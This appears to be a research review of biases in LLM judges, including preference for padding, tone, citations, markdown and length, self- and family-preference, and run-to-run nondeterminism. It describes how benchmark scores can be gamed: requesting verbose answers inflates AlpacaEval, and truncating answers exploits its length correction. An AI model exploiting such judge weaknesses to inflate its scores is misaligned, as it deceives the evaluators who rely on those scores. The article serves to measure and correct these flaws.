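A higher price doesn't mean less bias. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost $7.28 and Claude Haiku 5.5 less than a twentieth of that, including a short written explanation for each verdict. Averaged over all twelve tests in the study, Sonnet had 9.3 excess flips per 100 prompts and Haiku had 9.7. Sonnet did do better on the preference questions, where it chose the better answer 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Haiku, and repeated 96% of its verdicts, compared with 91%. The study's typed decision models write no explanation and cost only $0.02 to $0.20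 per 1,000 judgments, but all eight were biased by tone and by answer order.

### From rewarding padding to punishing it

The first two rows of the table show that GPT-3.5 Turbo chose answers more often when they were padded, while all five judges from 2026 chose them less often. The size of the effect depends on which answer is padded, and the same is true of tone and citations. The next table shows how often judges chose the better answer, using the median of the five judges for 2026.

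| Cue | Judge | No cue | Cue on the worse answer | Cue on the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 72% | 95% |
| Padding | 2026 judges | 97% | 98% | 85% |
| Emotional tone | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87% | 82% | 71% |
| Emotional tone | 2026 judges | 97% | 99% | 30% |
| Citation | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59% | 47% | 65% |
| Citation | 2026 judges | 67% | 89% | 31% |

Padding the worse answer made GPT-3.5 Turbo less accurate, while padding the better one made it look more accurate. Padding has the opposite effect on the 2026 judges, making them less likely to choose the padded answer. They already rejected the worse answer 97% of the time without padding, so padding it could hardly raise their accuracy. An evaluator who ran only CALM's original test, which pads the worse answer, would wrongly conclude that the newer judges ignore length.

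It is less clear whether the newer judges are wrong to mark down padded answers. The prompt included an instruction not to let length influence the verdict, and the padded answers were still correct. But both answers in each pair were correct from the start and differed mainly in clarity. If redundant sentences make the better answer less clear, some readers might also come to prefer the other one. Lukassen and colleagues did not ask people to judge the rewritten pairs, so their results show that padding changes verdicts, but not how many of those changes a careful reader would agree with.

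### Tone and invented sources

Emotional tone has the largest effect in the study. The pooled figures understate it by about half because they average rewrites of the better answer, which flip most verdicts, with rewrites of the worse answer, which flip almost none. The median 2026 judge kept only 20% to 25% of its original verdicts when the better answer was rewritten to sound sad, angry or fearful, and 56% when it was rewritten to sound cheerful. Ye and colleagues had already found this preference for neutral prose, and cheerfulness mattered least in their results too.

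A sensible reader might also reject a maths solution that insults the person asking, but that doesn't explain as well why cheerful answers lost many comparisons too. Once the researchers allowed for differences between judges, differences between prompts accounted for 90% of the variation in whether tone flipped an LLM judge's verdict. Some rewrites therefore flipped nearly every judge's verdict, and others flipped almost none. This could mean that some pairs are difficult for any judge, or that GPT-4-Turbo damaged the content or clarity of some answers when it changed their tone.

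LLM judges used to favour answers with citations but now usually mark them down. Among the seven judges, only GPT-3.5 Turbo still favoured cited answers. Adding a citation to the worse answer raised the median 2026 judge's accuracy from 67% to 89%, but adding it to the better answer lowered accuracy to 31%. The gain therefore came from a bias against citations, not better judgment. Quality still mattered, since cited answers won 31% of comparisons when they were better and 11% when they were worse, but the citation mattered more.

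All of these sources were invented, and some were implausible. One answer about the stages of a bird's life came with a supposed quotation from Nelson Mandela about birds leaving the nest. A judge that recognizes a fabricated source may be right to mark the answer down, but the experiment can't distinguish this from a general bias against citations. That would require the same test with real sources. Until someone runs it, evaluators should be wary of these judges' verdicts when comparing a system that cites sources with one that does not.

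The study is also limited to pairwise judging with a reference verdict for every pair, while many real evaluations depend on taste. Some rejected answers in the preference datasets may be as good as the preferred ones, which would affect the accuracy figures but not the excess flips. Two of the 2026 judges required some hidden reasoning and the other three ran without it, so the differences between them may partly come from this setting.

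### Markdown against plain prose

None of these tests changes formatting, but Soumik (2026) tested it directly. The paper is titled *Judging the Judges*, like the earlier study by Shi and colleagues. It appeared in April 2026, but its experiments ran from April to June 2025 on models of that time. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair had the same content, but one was in plain prose and the other in markdown, which produces headings, lists and bold type. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could call a tie.

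Soumik scored the bias as the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose. The score was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. If there were no ties, a score of 0.76 would mean the judge chose markdown in 88% of comparisons. On maths questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time. On creative writing, Claude Sonnet 4 had no preference and GPT-4o preferred prose.

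Markdown may be easier to read, especially in technical answers. To check this, two people, one of them the author, judged 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs. The gap suggests a bias, but the sample is small. With 60 human verdicts, a rough 95% interval is 44% to 70%, and its upper end is close to the 73% of the lowest of those four judges. The two people agreed on only 53% of pairs, about what chance would produce. The result is strong evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro and similar judges favour markdown more than these two readers did, but weak evidence about readers in general.

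The same study tested length in two ways. In 50 pairs, one answer was short and the other was the same answer expanded by Gemini 2.5 Flash without new facts. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly preferred the longer version, with scores of +0.44 and +0.40, and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaned the same way at +0.24. GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12. With 50 pairs, the margin of error can be nearly 0.3, so the last two scores could reflect no preference. In another 25 pairs, a complete answer was paired with a copy cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

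The second result matters because a judge that always chose the shorter answer would also avoid padding. These judges recognize missing content but disagree about text that adds little. Judges have therefore not moved steadily from rewarding length to punishing it, since those from 2025 differed in how they treated length. Elaboration in this study is also a milder form of padding than the deliberate repetition that Lukassen and colleagues used.

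### Which prompts and procedures helped

Soumik compared nine judging procedures, including a minimal prompt, a rubric with five criteria, a request to reason step by step, and showing the answers in both orders and recording a tie if the verdicts conflict. The best procedure on MT-Bench combined the rubric, the reasoning and both orders. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5%, Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 65.0% to 69.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o did not improve significantly. Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combined procedure cost about $0.001 per comparison, one fifteenth of what Claude Sonnet 4 cost with the same procedure.

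Some of the gain may come from judges calling more ties. People had called 24% of these pairs ties, while Gemini 2.5 Flash called 4% ties with the minimal prompt and 16% with the combined one. A tie is always wrong on LLMBar, a benchmark where one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. Asking about the answers in both orders lowered agreement on LLMBar for all five judges, by as much as 11 points for GPT-4o. Step-by-step reasoning was safer, and raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement from 74% to 87%.

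Better agreement with people did not mean less bias. The combined procedure barely changed the preference for markdown in Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.76 to 0.74) and slightly raised it in Claude Sonnet 4 (0.68 to 0.73). Reasoning alone reduced it more, to 0.60 and 0.49, but these are still strong preferences. No procedure reduced the preference for longer answers across all judges. Both reasoning and the combined procedure moved GPT-4o from neutral to favouring the longer answer, with scores of +0.26 and +0.28. Perhaps a judge that has to discuss an answer in detail finds more to praise in a longer one.

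Soumik recommends converting all answers to the same format before judging, or telling the judge to disregard formatting. Converting the answers removes the formatting differences, whereas a judge told to disregard them may still be influenced. But converting is the wrong choice if users will see the formatting and benefit from it, because the evaluation then ignores part of what makes an answer good.

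### Removing length with a regression

When evaluators can't rewrite the answers, they can try to remove the effect of length afterwards. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) did this for a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compared a candidate model's answers to 805 instructions with a fixed baseline model's answers. Developers could raise a candidate's score just by asking it for more detail.

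The correction starts with a logistic regression, which predicts the probability that candidate m beats baseline b on instruction x:

P(m wins) = logistic[θₘ − θ_b + φ × tanh(Δ/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ]

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The θ terms represent the two models' general strength. Δ is the candidate's length minus the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function makes the effect level off, so a huge difference in length counts for little more than a large one. The last term allows for instructions that are harder for one model than for the other.

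Once they have estimated these quantities, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average over the instructions:

corrected win rate = 100 × mean of logistic[θₘ − θ_b + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ]

Suppose two models are equally strong, φ is 1 and the candidate's answers are always one standard deviation longer. The tanh term is then 0.76, so the candidate wins 68% of comparisons, instead of the 50% it would win without the length term.

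The correction made the benchmark much harder to manipulate. The table shows win rates, in percent, before and after the correction. The researchers asked each model to be concise, gave no instruction about length, or asked for as much detail as possible.

| Model | Asked to be concise | No instruction | Asked for detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
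| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 15.8 | 9.2 → 19.3 | 12.8 → 22.0 |

The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. An older version of GPT-4 that gave short answers moved up 20 places on the leaderboard.

A regression cannot show why a longer answer won, so if a model writes more when it has more to contribute, the correction takes away credit the model earned. The correction also makes it possible to cheat by shortening answers. When most of GPT-4's answers were cut to a few characters, its win rate was 3.7% before the correction and 25.9% after it, because the regression attributed the losses to length. A penalty on large values of φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

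These figures are for a judge that rewarded length. The method can also correct for a judge that penalizes length, because φ can be negative. It would then raise the scores of candidates that write long answers.

### Has length bias vanished?

Norman and colleagues conclude that length bias is now much smaller. For each of their 21 judges, they correlated the difference in length between two MT-Bench answers with the verdict, and every correlation was below 0.011. They limit this result to one pairwise rubric. A correlation near zero is also weaker evidence of low bias than it looks, because length and quality can be correlated.

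Suppose a judge's preference depends on the difference in quality with weight a and on the difference in length with weight b, all in standard units. If quality and length have a correlation of ρ, the correlation between length and the judge's preference is

r = aρ + b.

With a = 0.5 and ρ = 0.3, a judge that ignores length (b = 0) still shows a correlation of 0.15, because longer answers tend to be better. A judge that penalizes length, with b = −0.15, shows a correlation of zero. A near-zero correlation is therefore evidence that a judge is neutral about length only if length and quality are unrelated in the data. It helps to compare the judge's correlation with that of human votes on the same pairs. If human votes correlate with length and the judge's do not, the judge gives longer answers less credit than people do.

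An average can also hide effects that cancel out, for example if a judge favors longer factual answers but shorter creative ones. With 2,391 comparisons, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.02, so differences between 0.001 and 0.010 are too small to rank the judges.

Controlled tests of the same models show that the correlation can miss much of a judge's length bias. In Norman and colleagues' data, the correlation was 0.001 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.003 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet these two judges most clearly preferred expanded answers in Soumik's experiment. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested length bias by adding a fixed, innocuous text to answers from LLMBar. The measured bias was 0.547 for the very small model Qwen3-1.7B and still about 0.13 for judges from MiniMax, even though MiniMax M2.7 had the lowest correlation in Norman and colleagues' data, at 0.0004.

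The five 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested no longer prefer padded answers, but padding still affects their verdicts. An evaluator can check a judge for this without knowing which answers are better. The judge first compares each pair twice without changes, to measure how often its verdict flips through noise. The evaluator then pads the answer that the judge preferred and, in a separate prompt, the one that it rejected. If padding the preferred answer causes more flips than noise does, the judge penalizes padding, and if padding the rejected answer does so, the judge rewards it. For 100 pairs this takes 400 verdicts, which would cost about $2.90 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 12 cents with Claude Haiku 5.5 at the prices in the study. A hundred pairs are enough to detect an effect as large as Sonnet's 14 excess flips per 100, but not to rule out a small one.

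## Preference for a judge's own answers and its model family

Estimates of self-preference depend heavily on the baseline researchers use for a judge's verdicts on its own answers. Published figures range from a gap of 73 percentage points in favour of the judge's own answers to no effect, and sometimes a preference for other models' answers.

### Why a high win rate proves little

The simplest measure is the own-answer win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers its own answer. Suppose a model writes the better answer to 80% of prompts and, as a judge, picks the better answer 90% of the time, regardless of which model wrote it. It then prefers its own answer in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of comparisons, even though it has no bias toward its own answers.

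In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer medical questions and rank each other's answers and their own. Claude Opus 5 preferred its own answer in 99.4% of comparisons, but the other judges also ranked its answers best. Qwen 3.8 27B preferred its own in only 18.8%, yet ranked its answers slightly higher than the other judges did. From these percentages alone, a reader would conclude that Opus is extremely biased and that Qwen underrates its own answers.

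In *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz, 2026), four LLMs judged 8,000 anonymous pairs of dictionary definitions, some from established English dictionaries and some by the same four models. Self-preference reached 73.3 percentage points for one judge. The abstract describes no adjustment for quality, so part of this gap may exist because that model's definitions were better. If the other three judges liked them just as much, the gap would not be evidence of self-preference. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues) points out that scores have the same problem as win rates, since a judge may give its own answers higher scores because they are better.

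### Checking against a correct answer

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used tasks whose answers a program can check: maths problems (MATH500), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and short programming tasks (MBPP+). Eleven open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven fixed opponents, with each pair shown in both orders.

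The researchers separated justified from harmful self-preference by looking at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. When the models chose their own answer to a maths problem, Qwen2.5-72B was right 97% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B was right 95% of the time. On the other two tasks, they were right in 81% to 89% of the cases where they chose their own answer. But when Qwen2.5-72B's own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer in 86% of maths pairs and 73% of knowledge pairs.

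Both results can be true because a strong model is rarely wrong. Suppose a judge's own answer is correct in 90 of 100 hypothetical pairs. If it chooses its own answer in 88 of those 90 pairs and in 8 of the other 10, it is right in 92% of the cases where it chooses itself (88 of 96), yet it misses 80% of its own errors. In the study, models that solved more problems were more accurate judges overall, but on maths and knowledge questions they were also more likely to choose their own answer when it was wrong.

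"Harmful" here describes the outcome, whatever its cause. A model that works out a maths problem wrongly will often prefer the same wrong result when another model presents it. The 86% therefore includes errors from not knowing the right answer as well as errors from favouring one's own text.

### Comparing with an equally wrong answer

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate the two with a substitution. They take a question on which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior, and measure how likely the judge is to choose that answer over a better one. They then replace the judge's answer with another model's wrong or inferior answer to the same question, and measure again:

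self-preference = P(judge picks its own worse answer) − P(judge picks another model's worse answer)

If the judge can't tell which answer is right, the two probabilities should be about equal. The researchers reran four earlier studies this way, with 37,448 queries. The table gives some of their results in percent. The middle column can be calculated from the other two.

| Judge and task | Picks its own worse answer | Picks another model's worse answer | Difference |
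|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, knowledge | 53.9 | 51.1 | +2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, knowledge | 62.0 | 42.7 | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, knowledge | 65.4 | 42.1 | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 54.1 | 34.1 | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, maths | 21.4 | 25.2 | −3.8 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSUM) | 47.2 | 70.0 | −22.8 |

Roytburg and colleagues summarize the effect of their control as 89.6%, but they describe this figure in several ways. In the abstract of *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, it is a possible reduction in measurement error. In the introduction, it is the share of measured self-preference that comes from the judge's uncertainty. The conference's version of the abstract could be read as saying that 89.6% of the effect survives the control.

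The results show that 89.6% is the average relative fall from the first column to the last, across the 50 combinations of judge and task other than news summaries. For Qwen2.5-72B on knowledge questions, the fall from 62.0 to 19.3 is 69%. When a judge chose its own worse answer less often than another model's, the fall is more than 100%. On average, 10.4% of the first-column figure remains, which is also the number given in the paper's conclusion.

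This average can understate the bias of individual judges, because negative results cancel positive ones. In 28 of the 54 combinations, including summaries, the judge still favoured its own answer by a statistically significant amount. The starting figure also included choices that were not due to bias. A judge that chose at random would pick its own answer in half of the cases where that answer was worse, and the control would rightly remove all of those choices.

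The remaining preference is concentrated in larger judges. On knowledge questions, the difference for Qwen2.5 rises with each increase in model size, from 2.8 points for the 3B model to 19.3 for the 72B model. The figures for the strongest models are based on few pairs because these models make few errors. Qwen2.5-72B has only 50 questions on this task and 20 on maths. A stricter test still supports the figures. It used only substitutes that reached the same wrong final answer as the judge, so a mistaken belief in that answer can't explain a preference for the judge's own version. Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own version by 13 points on average across maths, knowledge and code, and Qwen2.5-72B by 8.

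Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before the verdict. Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit from reasoning once they subtracted the rate for other models' wrong answers. With reasoning, the difference fell from 23.3 to 9.7 points for Llama 3.3 70B on knowledge questions, but rose from −2.8 to 18.4 points for Qwen2.5-14B on maths. Reasoning may help a judge find the right answer without reducing its preference for its own wrong answers over those of other models.

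The method works best where "equally wrong" has a clear meaning. Two summaries can both be worse than a third without being equally bad. The substitutes for GPT-4's summaries came from newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, and may have been better. GPT-4's result of −22.8 is therefore weak evidence of a bias against its own summaries, although it undermines the claim that GPT-4 favours them.

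### Do yes/no rubrics remove the effect?

Many evaluations now use rubrics, which are lists of requirements that a judge marks as met or not met. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether judges show self-preference even on such narrow questions. Twelve models judged their own and one another's answers against requirements that a program can also verify. Some requirements were writing instructions, such as avoiding commas (IFEval), and others were 5,685 tests of code (LiveCodeBench).

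The measure is the share of failed requirements that a judge wrongly marks as met in its own answers, divided by the same share for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On writing instructions, eleven of the twelve judges had ratios between 1.03 and 1.47, most of them statistically indistinguishable from 1. On code, the ratio was 0.8 for Qwen3 235B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6 for GPT-oss-120B and 20 for GPT-5.

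GPT-5's ratio of 20 needs careful interpretation because it comes from dividing by a very small number. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so it seldom passed failing code by unrelated models. The ratio could mean that it passed 20% of its own failing code and 1% of theirs, or 2% and 0.1%. GPT-5's errors may also be harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues checked this by comparing answers of similar difficulty, and GPT-5's ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in the three hardest groups. Another possible explanation is that GPT-5 misreads a problem when writing the code and again when judging it, so the code looks correct. Only a comparison with code that contains the same mistake could rule this out.

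Pombal and colleagues also used HealthBench, a medical benchmark with 48,562 criteria, many of them subjective. They took the majority verdict of five judges from different families as the reference and adjusted for each judge's general leniency. After this adjustment, GPT-5 overrated its own answers by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale, the small model Gemma 3 4B by 10.9, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 1.5. Llama 4 Maverick was almost exactly neutral. Unlike GPT-5, Sonnet and Maverick were among the five reference judges, so the reference may hide part of their bias.

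Criteria about communication or emergency referrals produced more self-preference than criteria about accuracy, and criteria that describe a fault produced more than criteria that describe a merit. In a comparison of several methods on writing instructions, using open models, pairwise judging produced much more self-preference than rubrics, while a single overall score produced about as little as a rubric. Rubrics of yes/no questions therefore reduce self-preference compared with pairwise judging, but do not remove it.

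### Comparing a judge with other judges

Most open-ended questions have no answer that a program can check, but an evaluator can still test whether a judge rates its own answer higher than other judges do. Ansari and colleagues did this with 620 questions from practising US physicians. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen line, answered every question. Each model then scored and ranked all eight answers, which were shown in random order without the models' names. The study contains 13,760 judgments, including those from tests on simulated consultations.

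For each answer, the main measure is

answer rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own judge.

Every judge ranks the same text, so writing well does not by itself give a model a self-preference score. On average, judges placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges placed them (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). The average ranks in the table follow from the published win rates and biases, since an answer that beats a share w of its seven rivals has an average rank of 1 + 7 × (1 − w).

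| Model | Average rank from its own judge | Average rank from the other seven | Answer rank bias | Own-answer win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | 56.8% |
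| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 18.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol stood out because it usually ranked its own answers first or second, while the other judges rated them average. This matters in medicine because OpenAI's models are the most common judges in medical AI benchmarks, according to a review that Ansari and colleagues cite.

The measure is less suited to ranking the judges by bias, because no answer can rise above first place. The other judges gave Claude Opus 5 an average rank of 2.0, so its measured bias could not exceed about 1.0, and it was 0.97. A forced ranking also slightly inflates the average bias. When a judge moves its own answer up by b positions, the other seven answers move down by b/7 on average. If every judge does this, the measured difference is b + b/7, so the average of 1.22 means that judges moved their own answers up by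 about 1.07 positions.

Scores and ranks gave opposite results for GPT-5.6 Terra. It scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, but ranked them 2.22 positions higher. A judge that scores every answer strictly can give its own answers lower scores than other judges do and still favour them in a direct comparison.

Revealing the models' names reduced the bias only a little, from 1.24 positions to 1.15 on 200 of the questions, so hiding names is not an effective safeguard against self-preference. The bias was also about the same, at 1.26, when judges ranked 100 sets of answers without any scoring criteria. It was smaller in the simulated consultations, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

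Length does not explain the pattern either. Longer answers generally ranked higher, by 1.31 positions for each doubling of length. But judges favoured their own answers to the physicians' questions less when those answers were longer than usual, and favoured their own consultations more when those were longer than usual.

The main weakness of this measure is that the other judges may be wrong. If GPT-5.6 Sol rewards something that physicians value and the other judges miss, the measure counts a good verdict as bias. Ansari and colleagues had not finished their comparison with physicians when they published. They also collected only one answer per model and question, and each judge ranked each set of answers only once.

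### Preference for relatives

Ansari and colleagues found that judges from a model's own family, including the model itself, ranked its answers 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. They note that this average can't show whether the related model has a preference of its own. Together with the 1.22, however, it gives a rough answer. Let e be the advantage an answer gets from its own judge and s the advantage it gets from the related judge, both relative to judges from other families. If the family figure weights the two judges equally, then

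(e + s) / 2 = 1.27 and e − s/7 = 1.22.

The second equation subtracts s/7 because the related judge is one of the seven other judges. The solution is e ≈ 1.39 and s ≈ 1.16, so on average a judge from the same family favours an answer almost as much as the model that wrote it does.

*Who Judges Matters* measures family preference directly, with judges that never see their own answers. Four judges, one from each of four open model families, compared answers that models from those families gave to 194 prompts. For each prompt, each judge compared all six pairs of families in both orders, for a total of 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. When the two orders produced different winners, each answer got half a win.

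The gap between a judge's support for its own family and its support for other families mostly measures the quality of the family's answers, so it is a poor estimate of family preference. Across the four families, the gap has a correlation of 0.95 with the strength of the answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62.0% of the available wins and the other families 46.0% on average, a gap of 16 points, but Qwen also wrote the strongest answers. The gap was about zero for the Yi judge, whose family wrote the weakest answers.

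The paper's corrected estimator compares judges instead of candidates. It asks whether Qwen answers win more often with the Qwen judge than with the other three. The share of wins that judge j gives to family c is

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + γ_jc,

where b_c is the general strength of the family's answers and γ_jc is any extra support from this particular judge. The γ terms sum to zero for each judge and for each family, so the average of the other three is −γ/3. For family f, the two estimates are therefore

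obvious gap = 4/3 × (b_f + γ_ff)

corrected lift = 4/3 × γ_ff.

The strength of the answers, b_f, drops out of the corrected lift.

| Family | Wins from its own family's judge | Wins from the other three judges | Obvious gap (rounded) | Corrected lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | +6 | +3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | +16 | +7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | +6 | +8.4 |
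| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 0 | +7.6 |

The average lift is 6.7 percentage points. Like the comparison in the medical study, this estimate relies on other judges to measure quality, so the researchers added human verdicts. On 248 pairs where two people agreed, adjusting for their verdict barely changed the same-family effect, from 0.370 to 0.382 in log-odds. If judges had favoured answers from their own family only because people also preferred them, the effect should have shrunk. The two people often disagreed, though (kappa 0.48), so small differences in quality may remain unaccounted for. The judges were also older open models, with none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google's Gemini line.

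### Self-recognition or familiar text

The best-known explanation for self-preference is that judges recognize their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng proposed it in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), a study of news summaries. Chen, Wei and colleagues describe the study as finding that judges that were better at identifying their own text also favoured it more strongly.

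Pombal and colleagues later also found that self-preference rises with a judge's ability to identify its own answers. But this correlation doesn't show that recognition causes the preference, since a distinctive style could make a judge more likely both to identify its own answers and to prefer them. On the news datasets from the original study, Roytburg and colleagues found no self-preference in GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 after adding their control.

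Naming the model that wrote each answer slightly weakened the preference. If judges favoured answers because they knew who wrote them, names should have strengthened it. This evidence is harder to interpret, because judges may already have recognized their own answers without names. Family preference is a stronger objection to the hypothesis. In *Who Judges Matters*, judges favoured text by other models in their family, so recognizing their own text can't be necessary for every preference of this kind, unless they mistake a related model's text for their own.

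Another explanation is that judges favour text that they find predictable. *Who Judges Matters* records the probability that the judge assigns to each token in the first 400 characters of every answer. The typical token had a probability of about 50% when the judge and the answer's author came from the same model family, and about 25% otherwise. Controlling for predictability reduced the same-family effect by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116 in log-odds, but the remaining effect was still statistically significant.

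This does not mean that predictability causes 61% of family preference, because shared training data could both make a related model's text more predictable and give the judge similar standards of quality. Coefficients in this kind of statistical model can also change when researchers add a variable, even without a causal link. None of these studies tested causation directly by varying the predictability of answers while keeping their quality fixed. Pombal and colleagues found only a weak link between self-preference and perplexity, another measure of predictability. Familiarity is therefore a plausible partial explanation, but the evidence for it is stronger for family preference than for self-preference.

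### Why the figures don't line up

Converting rank positions to win rates makes some of these figures easier to compare. In a ranking of eight, moving up one position means beating one more of seven rivals, which adds 14.3 percentage points to the win rate. The medical study's 1.22 positions therefore equal about 17 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 2.94 positions equal about 42. The average family lift is 6.7 points, and the largest gap for dictionary definitions is 73 points.

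Even in the same units, these figures measure different things. The dictionary gap may include real differences in quality, while the family lift compares judges on the same answers. Ties also lower the family lift, because more than half of the pairs changed winner when the answers swapped places and were counted as ties. On the remaining pairs the lift was 21 points, but that selection gives more weight to judges whose verdicts changed less often with answer order. Ratios such as GPT-5's 20 can't be converted into points without the underlying error rates.

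Studies can even differ on the direction of the bias. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two other LLMs had scored as nearly equal. They measured how often a judge chose its own answer in both orders, and subtracted how often it chose a given answer by another model in similar pairs. The difference was +0.31 for LongCat-Flash-Chat and −0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to neutral.

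Claude Sonnet 4.5's measured bias towards its own answers depends heavily on the method. It favoured other models' answers in Yang and colleagues' test, was roughly neutral on Pombal and colleagues' writing instructions, and wrongly passed its own failing code 1.8 times as often as failing code from unrelated models. Yang and colleagues' method does not check how other judges treat the same answers. If the two scoring models missed a flaw for which most judges would reject Sonnet's answers, Sonnet would seem biased against itself even though its judgement was accurate. The tasks also differ, and a model may well judge its own prose more harshly than its own code.

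An evaluator who has to use a judge related to one of the candidates can measure the effect by having that judge and two or three unrelated ones compare the same pairs of the candidates' answers, in both orders. If the related judge gives that candidate 58% of the wins and the unrelated judges give it 52% on average, the difference is 6 percentage points. Human verdicts on a sample of the pairs where the judges disagree can then show which judges are closer to readers' preferences.

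## Verdicts that change when the judge is run again or replaced

The biases described so far appear when something in the prompt changes. Verdicts can also change when the prompt stays the same but the judge is run again or replaced. Rerunning the same judge reveals noise, which averaging can reduce. Replacing the judge can also change which answers the verdicts systematically favour, and rerunning the old judge does not reveal that change.

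### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same verdict

Many hosted models let users set a temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. Even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token, identical prompts often produce different verdicts. A fixed random seed makes random choices repeatable, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that it doesn't prevent small numerical differences inside the server.

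Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces these differences to rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in a batch, and its software splits up the sums differently for different batch sizes. The token probabilities for one user's prompt therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is. This changes which token is chosen only when two tokens are almost equally probable, but one different token can change the rest of the text, including the verdict at the end.

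The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a test with a smaller model, this software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

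The experiment shows that batch size is one cause of varying output between runs for an open model on the lab's own server. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that the number and version of the graphics processors also affect the output. The effect is largest in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought.

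For commercial judges, these explanations are still hypotheses, because outsiders can't see or control a provider's batches and hardware. Another possible cause applies to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. The choice of subnetworks can depend on the other requests in the batch (*DiFR*, 2025). Some judges also don't offer temperature zero. OpenAI's service rejected any temperature setting when Zhang and Yang tested GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 for *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026).

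### Fifty verdicts on each pair

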